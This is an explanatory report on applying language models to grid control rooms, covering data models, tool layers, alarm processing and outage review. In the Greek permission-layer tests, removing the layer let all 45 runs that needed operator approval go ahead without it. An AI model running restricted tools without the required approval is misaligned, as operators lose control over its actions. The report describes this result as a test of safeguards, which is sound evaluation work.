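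A structured grid model records what equipment exists, how it connects and what its limits are. The standard vocabulary for such models is the Common Information Model (CIM), which utilities use to exchange grid data. Its size makes it awkward for a language model to use. *From Data Models to Knowledge Systems* (Olsen and Alexiev, 2026) counts 929 classes (types of object) and more than 5,200 properties, with some terms defined 20 times. Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) told the 2026 panel that language models hallucinate CIM classes and sometimes write queries in the wrong language.

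Statnett, Norway's transmission operator, and the software company Graphwise tried to get around this problem with Talk2PowerSystem, a project that ran from early 2025 to mid-2026. According to *Digitalization in the Automation Domain* (Olsen, 2025), one motive was that experienced power engineers were retiring. The language model translates a question into SPARQL, a query language for data stored as a graph of objects and relations.

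In CIM, a substation contains voltage levels, which may contain bays, which contain equipment. The equipment has terminals, which meet at connectivity nodes. To answer a simple question such as "Which substations have a line to Arendal?", a query has to follow this whole chain down from Arendal to the line and then back up to the substation at the other end. If the language model leaves out one kind of container, the query can still run and return an incomplete list.

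Graphwise's *Advancing Power System Analysis with AI and Semantic Data* describes two ways the project team simplified the model's task. The team cut the vocabulary to the 285 classes and 445 properties that its data used. It also had software compute shortcuts in advance, so that a single relation links a substation directly to any line that leaves it. The shortcuts nearly doubled the size of the stored graph but reduced the Arendal query to a few lines of code. Graphwise reports that the smaller vocabulary improved the model's queries but gives no accuracy figure. One test dataset, Nordic44, is a grid model with 44 substations, 68 lines and 530 current limits, so the word "rating" could refer to many different values.

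Even when a search finds the right part of the grid model, that data may be cut off before it reaches the language model. Manoharan and Sehgal (2026), in *Seed-Anchored Budget-Bounded Graph Rendering for Question Answering*, studied this problem at EPRI using grid models in CGMES, the European exchange format based on CIM. They gave a small language model at most 8,000 characters of grid data per question. The obvious layout describes all the objects and then lists the connections between them. Some objects, such as busbars and voltage levels, connect to several hundred others, so descriptions of these neighbours filled the space and the program cut off the connections that contained the answer. Among questions that required following more than one connection, the evidence remained in the text for only 12% on one test network and none on the other.

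Manoharan and Sehgal addressed this by changing the order. Their program writes out the object in the question and its direct connections first, then works outward until it reaches the character limit. The part nearest the object is always included in full if it fits within that limit, and the program can check this before it calls the language model. Accuracy rose from 45% to 97% on 100 new questions drawn from two encodings of the same small network, and was 83% on 100 questions phrased by people. None of the tests used an operational grid.

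The grid model supplies the ratings, but last night's flows are in a measurement database. Most such databases use the query language SQL. In *Large Language Model Assisted Operational Monitoring*, Akhtar, Rafy and Srivastava (2026) had a language model write SQL queries about batteries on a simulated distribution feeder. A separate program checked each query before it ran and allowed only read-only queries on approved views of the data. All 20 test queries ran without an error, and 19 retrieved the requested data. The other is worrying because the database accepted it and returned the wrong data.

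The checker did worse with requests it should have refused, rejecting seven out of ten unsafe or unsupported prompts. The paper also gives a 30% rate for queries that referred to a missing or unapproved field or view. These are probably the other three prompts, since all 20 ordinary queries kept to the approved views. Such a checker limits the harm a query can do, but can't verify that the query matches the question.

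The model needs access to a solver for calculations. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes how the French transmission operator RTE connected its simulation software to language models using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to data and programs. RTE's system offers 34 tools, grouped around tasks such as loading a network, running a power flow and testing N-1 security. *Grid-Orch* (2026) uses the same protocol for simulations of distribution grids.

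Most MCP servers handle each tool call as a new request, but RTE's server keeps the altered grid case in memory for the whole session. An engineer may load a case, take a line out, run a power flow and then ask for the same calculation with a second line also out. If the first change were lost, the solver could return correct results for the wrong grid. The server also filters long results before passing them to the model, because an N-1 study can produce far more output than fits in a context window. The full results stay available on request. The software has completed N-1 studies on full-size French grid models in preliminary tests, but Picault and Goubet give no success rate.

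Answering the question about last night's lines requires a rating from the grid model and a flow from the historian. A program can combine them only if it can match both to the same line. To make this possible, PNNL designed what it calls a data mesh, in which equipment records, SCADA measurements and simulation models use CIM as a shared vocabulary. Agents read from the mesh and call power flow solvers through MCP. Anderson warned the panel that stale data leads directly to invalid answers, so the mesh has to guarantee how fresh its data are. Khuhro's account describes the design but gives no test results.

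### When two sources disagree

Grid data often exist in several copies that don't match. Before the 2011 blackout in the US Southwest, for example, one transformer had two different impedances on record, and an assistant could have quoted either. Someone has to decide beforehand which source is authoritative for each kind of fact.

In *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, Fu and Gabriel (2026) describe learning this from difficult experience. They work for GE Vernova, which makes the control systems of the two gas power plants in the paper. The plants' rules forbid sending operational data off site. When a plant shuts itself down, engineers use the assistant to trace which conditions in the control logic could have caused the shutdown.

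The engineers usually exchanged this logic as a PDF, which ran to 6,979 pages for one gas turbine. The developers used a vision language model, which can read images, to reconstruct the connections from every page. The results for single pages looked plausible, but over the whole document only about half of the extracted connections were real and 36% of the equations were exactly right. Nearly two-thirds of the pages weren't diagrams, but the model reported components in them anyway. The printed labels didn't always match the controller's internal names, and connections that ran from one page to another were lost.

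The developers only then asked the controls engineers where the PDF came from, and learned that the design software could export the same logic as a table. Reading the PDF had taken 3.1 hours on four high-end graphics processors, while loading the table's 168,220 rows took less than ten seconds. Fu and Gabriel now advise developers to find out which program produced a document, and whether that program can export the underlying data, before building anything to read the document. They say this also applies to single-line diagrams, the standard drawings of an electrical network.

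An export can go out of date too. The developers rebuild their graph from a new export whenever the control logic changes, and they never mix revisions. The export records only how engineers programmed the controller, not what happened on a given day. Fu and Gabriel replayed a trip from October 2025 in which the graph pointed to a mismatch between a valve's commanded and measured positions. Archived measurements confirmed that the command had fallen from 100 to 40 while the valve stayed near 97. Similarly, a control room assistant should take a line's rating from the grid model but a breaker's position from SCADA, because the model can be out of date about what is in service, as MISO's was in 2003.

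Names can also be ambiguous. In one turbine's logic, the block name RUNG_1 occurs in more than 150 places. When a name has several matches, the assistant lists them and asks the engineer to choose. It declines questions that none of its functions can answer.

An earlier version was an agent that chose its own tools and decided when to stop, as Statnett's does. Fu and Gabriel replaced it with fixed plans for eight kinds of question. The software identifies the kind of question, usually by simple rules and otherwise with the language model's help, and then runs the matching plan. The model is now used mainly to explain the result. Fu and Gabriel compared the two versions on 40 questions, asking each one three times.

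| Measure | Agent choosing its own tools | Fixed plans |
|---|---|---|
| Answer score | 85% | 94% |
| Median response time | 14.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Response time, slowest 5% | Over 108.6 seconds | Over 12.7 seconds |
| Average overlap of retrieved items between repeated runs | 61% | 100% |

The agent made between 0 and 31 data requests per question, so it occasionally answered without looking anything up. The difference in answer scores is weaker evidence than the speed and consistency figures, because a language model did the scoring and all the questions concerned the surroundings of one alarm. An agent still makes sense for work that nobody can list in advance, such as an unusual planning study, but a fixed plan can handle questions that control rooms could ask every morning, such as "Which lines exceeded 90% of rating last night?"

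### Testing a permission layer on the Greek grid

Mylonas and colleagues still let the language model choose tools but put a layer of ordinary software between the model and the digital twin. The model can produce only a tool call or a final answer. The layer checks every tool call against a list of nine permitted tools, rejects invalid arguments and stops after five steps. Three tools need an operator's approval. For these, the layer issues a single-use token tied to the user, the session, the tool and its exact arguments. The token expires after five minutes by default. The operator has to approve through a separate prompt, so typing "yes" in the chat isn't enough. The layer also fills in the numbers, as described earlier, and logs every action.

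The benchmark has 118 tasks, including reading time series, running power flows and coping with missing data. The main test ran each task five times using Mistral-Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters, and the assistant completed 93.7% of the 590 runs. In the 310 functional runs, which were ordinary requests that should end in an answer from the data, it chose the right tool and the right main arguments 96.5% of the time. No tool that required approval ran without it, and every number in an answer came from the data or the request.

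In five of the 11 wrong selections, the model fetched a similar series, such as the day-ahead generation forecast instead of the load forecast. Five more had the wrong date or hour, and one returned the wrong number of notifications. Every figure in these answers was genuine. The layer guarantees where a number came from, but not that the number answers the question. It prints the source, time and arguments under each answer, so an attentive operator could notice the mistake.

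Mylonas and colleagues then ran the tasks three times each with the full system, with the layer removed, and with a rule-based router in place of the language model. The router matches words in the request to a tool.

| Measure | Full system | Without the layer | Router instead of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that went ahead without a required approval | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Answers with all numbers supported by data | 100% | 39.2% | 100% |
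| Right tool, functional runs | 96.8% | 95.2% | 77.4% |
| Functional runs completed | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |
| All runs completed | 94.1% | 29.1% | 82.2% |

Once the layer was removed, all 45 runs that needed approval went ahead without approval. This was almost inevitable, since nothing else was in place to stop them. The stakes were also low, because the three restricted tools start a line-outage simulation or a forecast and do not operate equipment. Still, the result shows that this model could not serve as its own safeguard.

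The 39.2% measures the effect of removing the whole layer, not a general rate at which language models make up numbers. Removing the layer took away several protections at once, including the data summaries, the labels for numbers and the warnings about missing data. In a separate test on numerical tasks, Mylonas and colleagues switched off only the summaries and the final number check, and 93.2% of answers still had supported numbers.

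The router scored 77.4%, below the language model, mainly because it could pick only one tool per request and so failed all 12 tasks that needed two. On the 50 tasks that needed a single tool, it was right 48 times (96%) and mistook wind for solar in the other two. The language model was also right 96% of the time on those tasks in the main test (239 of 250 runs). The 12 two-tool tasks all used the same sequence, so one extra rule might have let the router handle them. The benchmark also generated its requests from templates, which suits a program that looks for set words. A language model should do better when tired people phrase requests in their own way, which this benchmark hardly tests.

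Mylonas and colleagues wrote both the system and the benchmark, and developed the prompt with Mistral-Nemo. A script approved the proposals in place of an operator, so the test can't show whether a real operator would read a request before approving it. The group plans a control room simulation that will test, among other things, whether operators notice answers from the wrong source.

The digital twin is also simplified, with 35 network nodes and 46 lines, and it divides Greece's total measured demand equally among 20 loads. If an operator asked it which lines exceeded 90% of their rating last night, it could calculate precise figures that differ from what the lines actually carried.

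The layer's checks added only 12 to 16 milliseconds to a request, while the typical answer took about two seconds for one user. The same protections held with three other models, in 1,416 runs altogether, though this doesn't prove that they never fail. All four models were fairly small and ran on a single local graphics processor, so the tests are weak evidence of how a leading hosted model would perform.

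### Local or hosted models

A hosted model runs on a provider's computers and receives each request over a network. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so a utility can run the model on its own machines. The choice affects how capable the assistant is, who sees the grid data and who decides when the model changes.

Hosted models are more capable, though perhaps not by much on basic knowledge. In EPRI's tests on power-sector questions, the leading models scored 83–86% on multiple choice and the best open-source models about 81%. The gap may be wider on tasks harder than multiple choice. Accuracy dropped by about 27 points when the questions were open-ended, and even the top models scored only 46–71% on the expert-level ones.

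An assistant needs a more capable model when its developers leave more of the work to the model. Picking one of nine tools is a fairly simple task, and in the Greek test the smallest of the four models did it best, though the prompt had been written for that model. Fu and Gabriel found that their assistant could run on a single server at the plant once the language model no longer had to plan each search. An assistant that has to design its own study, or recover when a solver fails, would benefit more from the extra capability of a hosted model.

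The risk of exposing grid data is a reason to prefer local models. PNNL (2024) partly avoided this risk in ChatGrid, a tool that draws maps of the grid. The language model receives only the labels of the database columns, such as "capacity" or "location", and writes an SQL query that runs on PNNL's internal database. The results never go to the model. This works when the output is a map or a table, but to explain last night's overloads in a sentence, the model normally needs the overload data. The user's question can also reveal information, such as a utility's concern about a particular line.

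Some utilities can't use hosted models at all. The gas plants' rules forbid them, and grid security standards also discourage them. As a compromise, a vendor can run the model in a private data centre. According to Khuhro, OATI does this with Genie. This keeps the data off public services, but the utility must still trust the vendor.

A utility that runs a language model locally decides when to replace it, and earlier test results still apply to the model until then. A hosted provider can update or withdraw a model on its own schedule, and the utility then has to repeat its tests. A new tool description, a revised grid model or a different prompt can alter an answer as easily as a new language model can, so the utility needs to record their versions too. Olsen and Alexiev recommend treating grid models like software code, with versions and tests.

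Running a model locally also makes the utility responsible for keeping it available. On the Greek system's single graphics processor, the median response time rose from 1.9 seconds with one user to 6.9 seconds with eight. A few requests timed out. In an emergency, everyone in the control room might use the assistant at once.

A local model with a short list of tools seems the better choice for looking things up in live grid data, because the task doesn't need the strongest model and the data stay in-house. A hosted model makes more sense for planning studies on public or synthetic grid data, where a stronger model helps more and a leak would do less harm.

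## Sorting and explaining alarms

In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. Language models seem well suited to reducing a flood to a few sentences, and several laboratories have built tools that attempt this. However, most of their published tests and demonstrations cover the easier task of answering questions about alarms already on record.

### How one fault causes hundreds of alarms

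Most alarms follow simple rules. When a measurement rises above its upper limit, the software raises an alarm, and it clears the alarm when the measurement falls back. Other alarms report a change of state, such as a breaker opening. Each device follows its own rule regardless of the others, so the number of alarms depends on how many devices detect a fault, not on how serious the fault is.

Suppose lightning strikes a line between two substations, Alder and Birch. Protective relays at both ends detect the high current and signal the breakers to open. Each relay reports that it started and that it tripped, and each breaker reports that it opened, sometimes once for each of the three phases. About a second later the breakers close again automatically. If the fault is still there, they reopen and the messages repeat. The fault also lowers voltages across the region. If readings from 60 meters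 leave their normal range and then return to it, that alone produces 120 messages. If a breaker at Birch also fails to open, backup relays open the other breakers on the same busbar, which disconnects several healthy lines and sets off more alarms.

The operator has to work out from this list what failed (the Alder–Birch line and one breaker), what followed from it (the loss of the healthy lines) and what needs action now. The urgent item may be a single alarm among the voltage messages, showing that a neighbouring line has taken on the lost lines' power and is overloaded. The operator can't repair the struck line in the next ten minutes, but the overload has a time limit. A tool can therefore name the root cause correctly and still leave out the overload, which matters most.

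Control rooms store far more records than their operators see. The Australian grid operator AEMO's system logged 8.8 million alarm records in two months of 2023, or about 100 a minute. Most came from communications and computer systems and were not real alarms. These findings appear in Kelly (2024), *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3*, which reports on work by EPRI, RMIT University and AEMO for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Mitrentsis, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Pipelines for Intelligent Alarm Management in Power Systems*, mention hundreds of thousands of SCADA events a day at some European grid operators.

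*Keeping Up with the Landscape* (Hemmati, Custer and colleagues, 2023) found over a million alarms from voltage regulators at the Oklahoma utility OG&E in January 2023. These made up 93% of the log, but they cleared so quickly that they never appeared on the operators' screens. Alarm volumes can also jump from one month to the next. One type of recloser, a distribution-line breaker that closes again by itself, produced 2,981 alarms in April and 184,782 in May.

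Far fewer alarms can overwhelm people. *A Comprehensive Review of Alarm Processing in Power Systems* (2024) cites an industrial system that exploded after 275 alarms in 11 minutes, an average of one every 2.4 seconds.

A low alarm count doesn't mean that all is well, either. Kelly's team first searched AEMO's records for alarm spikes to find past incidents, but found that some major incidents had caused no large spike. On 8 June 2023, AEMO's operators logged a kind of failure that they don't normally plan for, yet alarm activity barely rose. An assistant triggered only by a surge in alarms would have missed it.

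### Priority rules, expert systems and machine learning

Utilities usually begin by deciding which alarms need an operator's attention. OG&E's two types of recloser had 57 and 45 alarm points. Recloser specialists reviewed each one, senior operators checked the result, and only nine points remained on the list for action. On OG&E's scale, priority 8 requires an immediate response, 7 an immediate analysis and 6 a response within a day. Everything lower goes to a second display. These rules would have cut the number of alarms on the main screen in May from 184,782 to 1,057.

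Priority rules are predictable, and staff can review them before a storm. But they set each priority by device, regardless of conditions elsewhere on the grid, so a breaker trip gets the same priority whether the parallel line is in service or out for maintenance. The OG&E figures also show only how many alarms would leave the main screen, not whether operators would have needed any of them.

Repairing some alarms matters more than prioritizing them. EPRI's *Improving Distribution Control Center Situational Awareness with New Alarm Management Philosophies* (2020) lists seven steps, and fixing "bad actors", the points that produce the most nuisance alarms, comes well before any real-time processing.

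Expert systems relate alarms to each other. Engineers write down which relays and breakers should operate for each kind of fault, and the software compares these patterns with the alarms it receives. On a feeder with a breaker at the substation and a recloser further out, a fault beyond the recloser should open only the recloser. If the breaker opens as well, the recloser may have failed to clear the fault. This method works well for faults that the engineers foresaw, and the software can list the alarms behind its conclusion. But engineers have to revise the patterns whenever the grid or its relay settings change. Liu's *Real Time Machine Learning for Power Grid SCADA Alarm Event Detection* also lists integer programming, an optimisation method that can identify false alarms, for instance by finding the explanation that assumes the fewest false alarms.

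According to the 2024 review, researchers have concentrated too much on locating faults. Automatic equipment now handles many faults on its own, and operators need more help with rare events.

Machine learning can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, provided someone labels enough examples. For the AEMO project, operators marked which past alarms had belonged to real incidents, and the team trained a small neural network on five features of each alarm, including its location, category and priority. The network was right about 93% of the time on 82 test alarms, but always answering "no" would have been right 80% of the time, because 66 of the 82 did not belong to an incident. The network made about six errors, and Kelly doesn't break them down. If all six were missed incident alarms, the network missed more than a third of the 16 alarms that did belong to incidents.

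The most useful thing the network does may be to display a past incident beside each alarm, with a measure of how similar the two are. Finding the match takes less than a second and gives the operator something to check. A breaker that opens for planned maintenance produces much the same alarm as one that trips, so the software has to check the outage schedule before it compares the alarm with past incidents.

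Mitrentsis and colleagues propose five similar tools, which group alarm texts, group whole floods of alarms, find similar alarms, spot outliers and suggest alarm types. They tested three of them on real data from a transmission operator. *Power Grid Monitoring Alarm Events Identification Based on Large Language Model* (Xu, Cong and colleagues, 2025) uses BERT to identify fault events. BERT is an older kind of language model that is better suited to classifying text than to writing it.

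None of these methods explains much in words. An operator who sees an oil leak alarm can check for oil right away, but a high transformer temperature has several possible causes, which the operator has to know or look up. Newer language models could help most by explaining the possible causes of such alarms.

### aLLarMa and the prototype before it

The AEMO project also built one of the first language model tools for alarms. AEMO's security rules prohibited using language models on its data, even for testing, so the team used synthetic alarms. Alarm text names a device but not what it connects to. The team therefore stored the alarms in a knowledge graph, a database of objects and the relations between them. Such a system would process a question such as "Which breakers at Alder opened, and which lines do they switch?" in four steps.

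1. Software has already read the alarms and added each substation and device to the graph. In the prototype, a language model did this one alarm at a time.
2. The language model receives the question, a description of the graph and some example queries. It writes a query in Cypher, a language for searching graphs.
3. The database runs the query and returns the matching breakers and lines.
4. The language model turns these results into a sentence.

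In demonstrations, the prototype correctly listed the devices and substations and answered a question about a single device. But the team had matched a limited set of prompts to queries designed in advance, and Kelly warns that free-form questions would not produce accurate results. The graph also lacked times and priorities, so the prototype couldn't have sorted alarms by either. Its method of building the graph would also be hard to use in a real control room. At AEMO's average of 100 records a minute, a single model processing them in turn would have 0.6 seconds for each. Kelly notes that ordinary code can build the graph just as well.

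Kelly then developed aLLarMa with Saumil Shah and Wenyuan Tang of North Carolina State University. *Control Center of the Future* (Singhvi, 2025) lists the problems they had to solve. General-purpose models don't recognise the abbreviations in alarm text, the network model is kept separate from the alarms, and operators can't accept nonsense answers to important questions. aLLarMa puts alarms and network data into one large graph, so a query can start from an alarm, find the breaker that caused it and continue to the substation at the other end of the line.

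Users of the demonstration site can search for voltage alarms, list alarms by hour or find chattering alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly. An expert mode shortens the explanations. The tool can run on a laptop with an open-weight model or in a private cloud with a stronger hosted one.

EPRI says aLLarMa has guardrails that "eliminate hallucinations". Such guardrails can stop a model from inventing a breaker, but the tests on the Greek grid showed that an answer made only of real data can still be wrong. For instance, if an operator asks which breakers tripped, a query for every breaker that opened will also return any that a crew opened on purpose.

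*aLLarMa*, by Shah, Kelly and Tang, presents a benchmark with two groups of tasks, retrieval and modification. Modification presumably means changing the graph, which is riskier than retrieval because a wrong change can also spoil later answers. The tests ran on a workstation with one consumer graphics card and on a small 240-watt computer, both of which would fit in a control room. The raw logs are public, so a utility can study individual failures as well as averages. Neither group of tasks measures whether the tool puts the most urgent alarm first.

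Tests in other fields give some idea of how often language models write faulty graph queries. In *CypherBench* (2024), GPT-4o got 60% of queries right, and no model with fewer than 10 billion parameters exceeded 20%. TypeDB's *Benchmarking LLM query generation across SQL, Cypher and TypeQL* found that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote 58% of Cypher queries correctly without examples and 84% with examples and other guidance. TypeDB sells a competing query language, so it had no incentive to overstate the Cypher results.

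For questions that somebody anticipated, queries written in advance do better than those written by a language model, as the fixed plans at the gas plants did. In Samyama's *Knowledge Graphs for Industrial Operations*, which reports the vendor's own test, prepared queries passed 137 of 139 industrial tasks and took 63 milliseconds on average, while queries written by a language model passed 115 and took 5.9 seconds. In a control room, prepared queries could cover the questions that come up in every storm. Model-written queries are better suited to reviewing an alarm flood the next day, when someone has time to check them.

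### SEA-IT

SEA-IT (SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool), the eGridGPT project's locally run alarm tool, is meant to do more of the work in real time. Kroposki shows a dashboard that places alarms on a map and gives them a priority and an action time, which is presumably how soon the operator must respond.

In the example on his slides, an operator asks the tool to check the alarms after an event and run simulations. Software adds to the request material from an alarm database and the operating instructions, and agents then call other programs. The tool reports that lines at many substations are down and that no measurements are arriving, and it proposes restarting the communication link. Restarting the link is a sensible first step, because a substation that has stopped sending data can look much like one that has lost its lines.

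The tool then reports overloaded lines and a falling frequency, and proposes a new power flow calculation followed by a redispatch. Finally, it uses a demand forecast to warn of a possible energy emergency alert, the formal notice that supplies are running short, and brings up the relevant NERC procedure.

Until the link is restored, however, a power flow calculation would rely on old or estimated values for the substations that have stopped sending data. Any overload it showed might have already ended or never existed. The slides illustrate a workflow and do not report a test. Neither Kroposki nor Choi gives figures for how often the priorities, action times or proposals are right.

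### Past alarms and live ones

An assistant's answers to questions about past alarms are fairly easy to check. A question such as "How many breakers opened at Alder between 14:00 and 15:00?" has one correct answer, which a database expert can work out independently. The EPRI prototype and aLLarMa's benchmark both involve questions like this.

Ranking live alarms is harder to test because someone first has to decide which ones mattered. The right order also changes as an alarm flood develops. An overload on a parallel line may be tenth on the list at 14:02 and first at 14:03, after another line trips. A fair test would replay a flood at its original speed and give the software only the alarms that had arrived by each moment. None of the groups behind these language model tools has published results from such a test. The nearest evidence comes from an offline test of AEMO's classifier, which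 is not a language model.

Alarm text alone may not be enough to rank alarms. Lines at 101% and 140% of their rating can produce the same overload message, although the second is far more urgent. According to *A Rule-Aware Prompt Framework for Structured Numeric Reasoning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), most language model tools for the grid still work from logs, alarm messages and documents rather than directly from measurements. Wiegers and Liu (2025) call the ability of language models to find anomalies in large sets of numerical data "largely unexplored". They evaluated one open-weight model on a 14-node test network, which is very different from a live control room. It seems safer to have ordinary software calculate the loading and the time left, and to have the language model explain the result.

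### What a good filter would miss

When critical alarms are rare, most of the alarms that even an accurate filter flags can be non-critical. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 alarms are critical, and that a filter catches 98% of the critical ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, the results would be as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical alarms | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5 |
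| Other alarms | 49.75 | 945.25 | 995 |
| All alarms | 54.65 | 945.35 | 1,000 |

The operator has about 55 alarms to read instead of 1,000, and about five of those 55 are real. The filter misses one critical alarm per 10,000 alarms on average. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, because the filter classifies about 95% of alarms correctly, while a filter that flagged nothing would classify 99.5% correctly. Cutting the false-flag rate from 5% to 1% would shorten the list to about 15 alarms, a third of them real, without changing the number of misses.

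The average also doesn't show how misses cluster. If misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one of the five critical alarms is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. But critical alarms in a flood often come from the same fault, and if the filter doesn't recognise that fault, it may miss all five at once. In the extreme case where it always catches all five or none, the average number of misses is the same, but in one flood out of 50 the filter would show the operator none of the critical alarms.

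How the filter treats the 945 unflagged alarms therefore matters a great deal. If it only reorders the list, an operator who receives a phone call about a line can still look for an alarm the filter missed. If it hides that alarm, the screen looks as if nothing had happened, much as it did in Ohio in 2003. Reordering does not fully solve the problem, because few people will read as far as the 900th alarm during a storm.

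Control rooms already use fixed rules to hide some alarms. AEMO's EMS suppresses low-priority alarms, and OG&E's plan moves them to a second display. Engineers can work out in advance exactly which alarms such a rule will hide. They can't review a language model's choices the same way, because those choices may change with the wording of the prompt or the other alarms in the list.

A fixed rule should therefore guarantee that some things always appear, whatever the language model's ranking:

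- breakers that open without a command or planned work to explain it
- lines above their emergency rating, and voltages or frequency outside their limits
- loss of data from a substation, or failure of the state estimator or contingency analysis
- failure of the alarm software itself, which NERC requires a separate monitor to report
- the number of alarms not shown, with a link to the full list

In a severe storm, even this list could fill the screen. Software could then show one line per substation with the number of alarms there, as long as the operator can open the line and see each alarm. The list has to stay short in normal conditions too, or operators will learn to ignore it.

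### How errors reach the operator

A summary may give a plausible root cause at the wrong substation. In the lightning example, breakers opened at both Alder and Birch, so a diagnosis of a stuck breaker at Alder would sound as plausible as the correct one. The order of events might show which diagnosis is right, but AEMO's SCADA data record time only to the second, and relays and breakers can act within a tenth of a second, so several steps can have the same time stamp. The operator might send a crew to Alder when the faulty breaker is at Birch. If the summary listed the alarms behind its diagnosis, the operator could see that the Alder breaker had reported opening.

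A summary can also merge two separate faults. Suppose a second line at Birch fails four minutes after the first. If the summary treats this as a consequence of the lightning strike, the operator will expect one repair where two are needed. A model can learn this mistake from its training data. To save labour, the AEMO project automatically labelled alarms from the affected substations as part of an incident if they fell within 30 minutes of the incident's log entry. This rule would put both Birch faults in the same incident. Kelly suggests giving these labels less weight than the ones operators added by hand. A new fault current reported by a relay is a good reason to start a separate incident.

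Late answers can be hard to recognise because they may have been correct when the model started work. A summary of the alarms up to 14:02 might appear at 14:04, after another line has tripped. Each summary therefore needs to show the time of the last alarm it covers, with a warning if critical alarms have arrived since.

The assistant may also show nothing or report no matching alarms, which could mean a quiet grid, a broken data link or a query that didn't fit the alarm text. Kelly describes this text as sometimes truncated and inconsistent in format, so a search for "breaker" can miss an alarm that uses "CB", for circuit breaker. Showing how many alarms were searched would help operators tell these cases apart. During a storm, "0 of 0 alarms since 14:00" points to a lost data feed. If the count is "0 of 1,240", alarms are arriving, and the operator can ask for every alarm from that substation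 and read the originals.

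## Reviewing planned outages and drafting switching orders

Before a crew can work on a transmission line, engineers have to review the outage request to decide whether the grid can do without the line, and someone has to write a switching order, which lists the steps that make the line safe to touch. An error in a switching order can kill a worker. Reviewing requests and writing orders both involve a lot of text, which makes them natural candidates for a language model. The California ISO already uses one to help review outage requests. Most of the published work on switching orders is Chinese.

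### From request to approval

Suppose a utility wants to take the Alder–Birch line out of service on Tuesday 14 April, from 08:00 to 16:00, to replace insulators. If the line is in the region that the California ISO oversees as reliability coordinator, the utility enters a request in the ISO's outage management system. The request must include the start and end times, the time needed to return the line to service, the equipment that will be out, the switching boundaries and a description of the work.

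The timetable below follows the *Outage Coordination Process* (2020) of the California ISO (CAISO). CAISO has since revised the procedure, but *Inside CAISO's Journey to Efficiency and Reliability with AI* (Gopinathan, Thakur and Rahimi, 2025) shows nearly the same stages.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Deadline for an optional study of April's outages |
| 15 February | Deadline for a second optional study |
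| Monday 6 April, 00:01 | Deadline for the mandatory weekly study; the utility must have finished its own study by then |
| 12 April | CAISO studies conditions two days ahead |
| Night of 13 April | Operators verify the list of next-day outages |
| 14 April | The utility switches the line out and work begins |

In these studies, engineers repeat the N-1 test with the line out. If Alder–Birch is one of three identical 100 MW lines, taking it out cuts the total they can securely carry from 200 MW to 100 MW, because either of the other two might fail. The utility may then have to attach an operating plan that limits the transfer while the crew is working. CAISO doesn't allow an outage without a study showing acceptable results. If its study disagrees with the utility's and nobody can find a mistake in either, the more cautious result applies.

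CAISO keeps checking planned outages after the weekly study because conditions can change. According to CAISO's *Operations Planning Analysis (Next Day)* (2023), utilities normally get the results of the two-day-ahead study between 8 and 10 in the evening. On the last night, operators at CAISO and the utilities confirm that the outages in the system match the work crews will do. CAISO's *Outage Review and Coordination* (2024) tells utilities to check the times, the equipment and any changed ratings. Even a utility with no planned outages has to confirm that it has none, because requests sent from another company's software sometimes fail to register, and an assistant that reads only CAISO's database would miss them.

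The database can also mislead an assistant because it marks an outage as "Implemented" at the scheduled start time and "Completed" at the scheduled end, whatever has happened in the field. If the crew is two hours late, an assistant that relies on this status will report at 09:00 that the Alder–Birch line is out of service while it is still carrying power. Checking the breaker positions in SCADA would reveal the error.

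### How Genie reviews the requests

Before Genie, staff did most of this reading by hand. GovTech's *AI Gets Plugged Into Managing California’s Electric Grid* describes grid managers going through the next day's outages at about 6 p.m. each day, looking for keywords and calculating how the loss of a line or transformer would affect supply. Latitude Media reported that OATI began the project by meeting with more than 200 CAISO staff over several months. The project team then listed eight possible uses and rated the need for each. It rated five high, including the nightly review, and rated only one low, which was writing new outage requests from a prompt.

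In the pilot's design, the nightly review works roughly as follows.

1. A scheduler starts the job and fetches the next day's outages from the outage management system.
2. Genie retrieves the relevant operating procedures and fetches data from OASIS, CAISO's public market data site.
3. One agent scans the notes in each request for keywords, and another compares the request with similar past outages.
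4. Genie writes a report on missing, mismatched and significant outages, which staff can open as a table or spreadsheet.

The keyword agent checks whether engineers' notes match what they enter in the form. It corrects misspellings and uses a dictionary to group terms such as "nomogram", "nomo" and "NG". A nomogram is a chart that shows how the limit on one transmission path depends on the flow on another. The language model then compares the notes with the form. If the notes for the Alder–Birch outage mention a nomogram but nobody has entered one, the agent flags the request. Abbreviations remain a likely source of errors, since "NG" in a note about a power station could also mean natural gas.

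The similarity agent converts each request into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and retrieves the past outages with the closest vectors. The language model then looks for differences between the new request and those outages. If the last three Alder–Birch outages all required a particular power station to reduce its output, and the new request doesn't mention that station, the agent can flag the omission. It can't do this if engineers left the station out of the past requests too. It may also flag the omission wrongly if a new line has since removed the need for the reduction.

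Genie's checks don't replace the network studies. A request can match its notes and every past outage, but the planned outage can still overload a line because this week's demand is higher or another line is also out. Two hundred transmission requests make 19,900 possible pairs, and only a power flow calculation can show which pairs conflict.

The 2025 design used the open-weight models Llama 3 and Mistral, adapted to OATI's data. That July, CAISO staff were testing four agents separately. Abhimanyu Thakur, an OATI vice-president, told Latitude Media that OATI didn't want to release one giant system and only then check its accuracy. A test version was due to be ready inside the outage management system by 15 December.

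By the 2026 panel, the system had grown. Khuhro describes an agent that writes the nightly report, another that answers questions about procedures and past outages, and a third that monitors critical outages during the day and sends alerts when conditions change. Staff use them through a chatbot, the report and a map of each balancing authority's spare capacity. Reviewers can see the evidence behind each recommendation.

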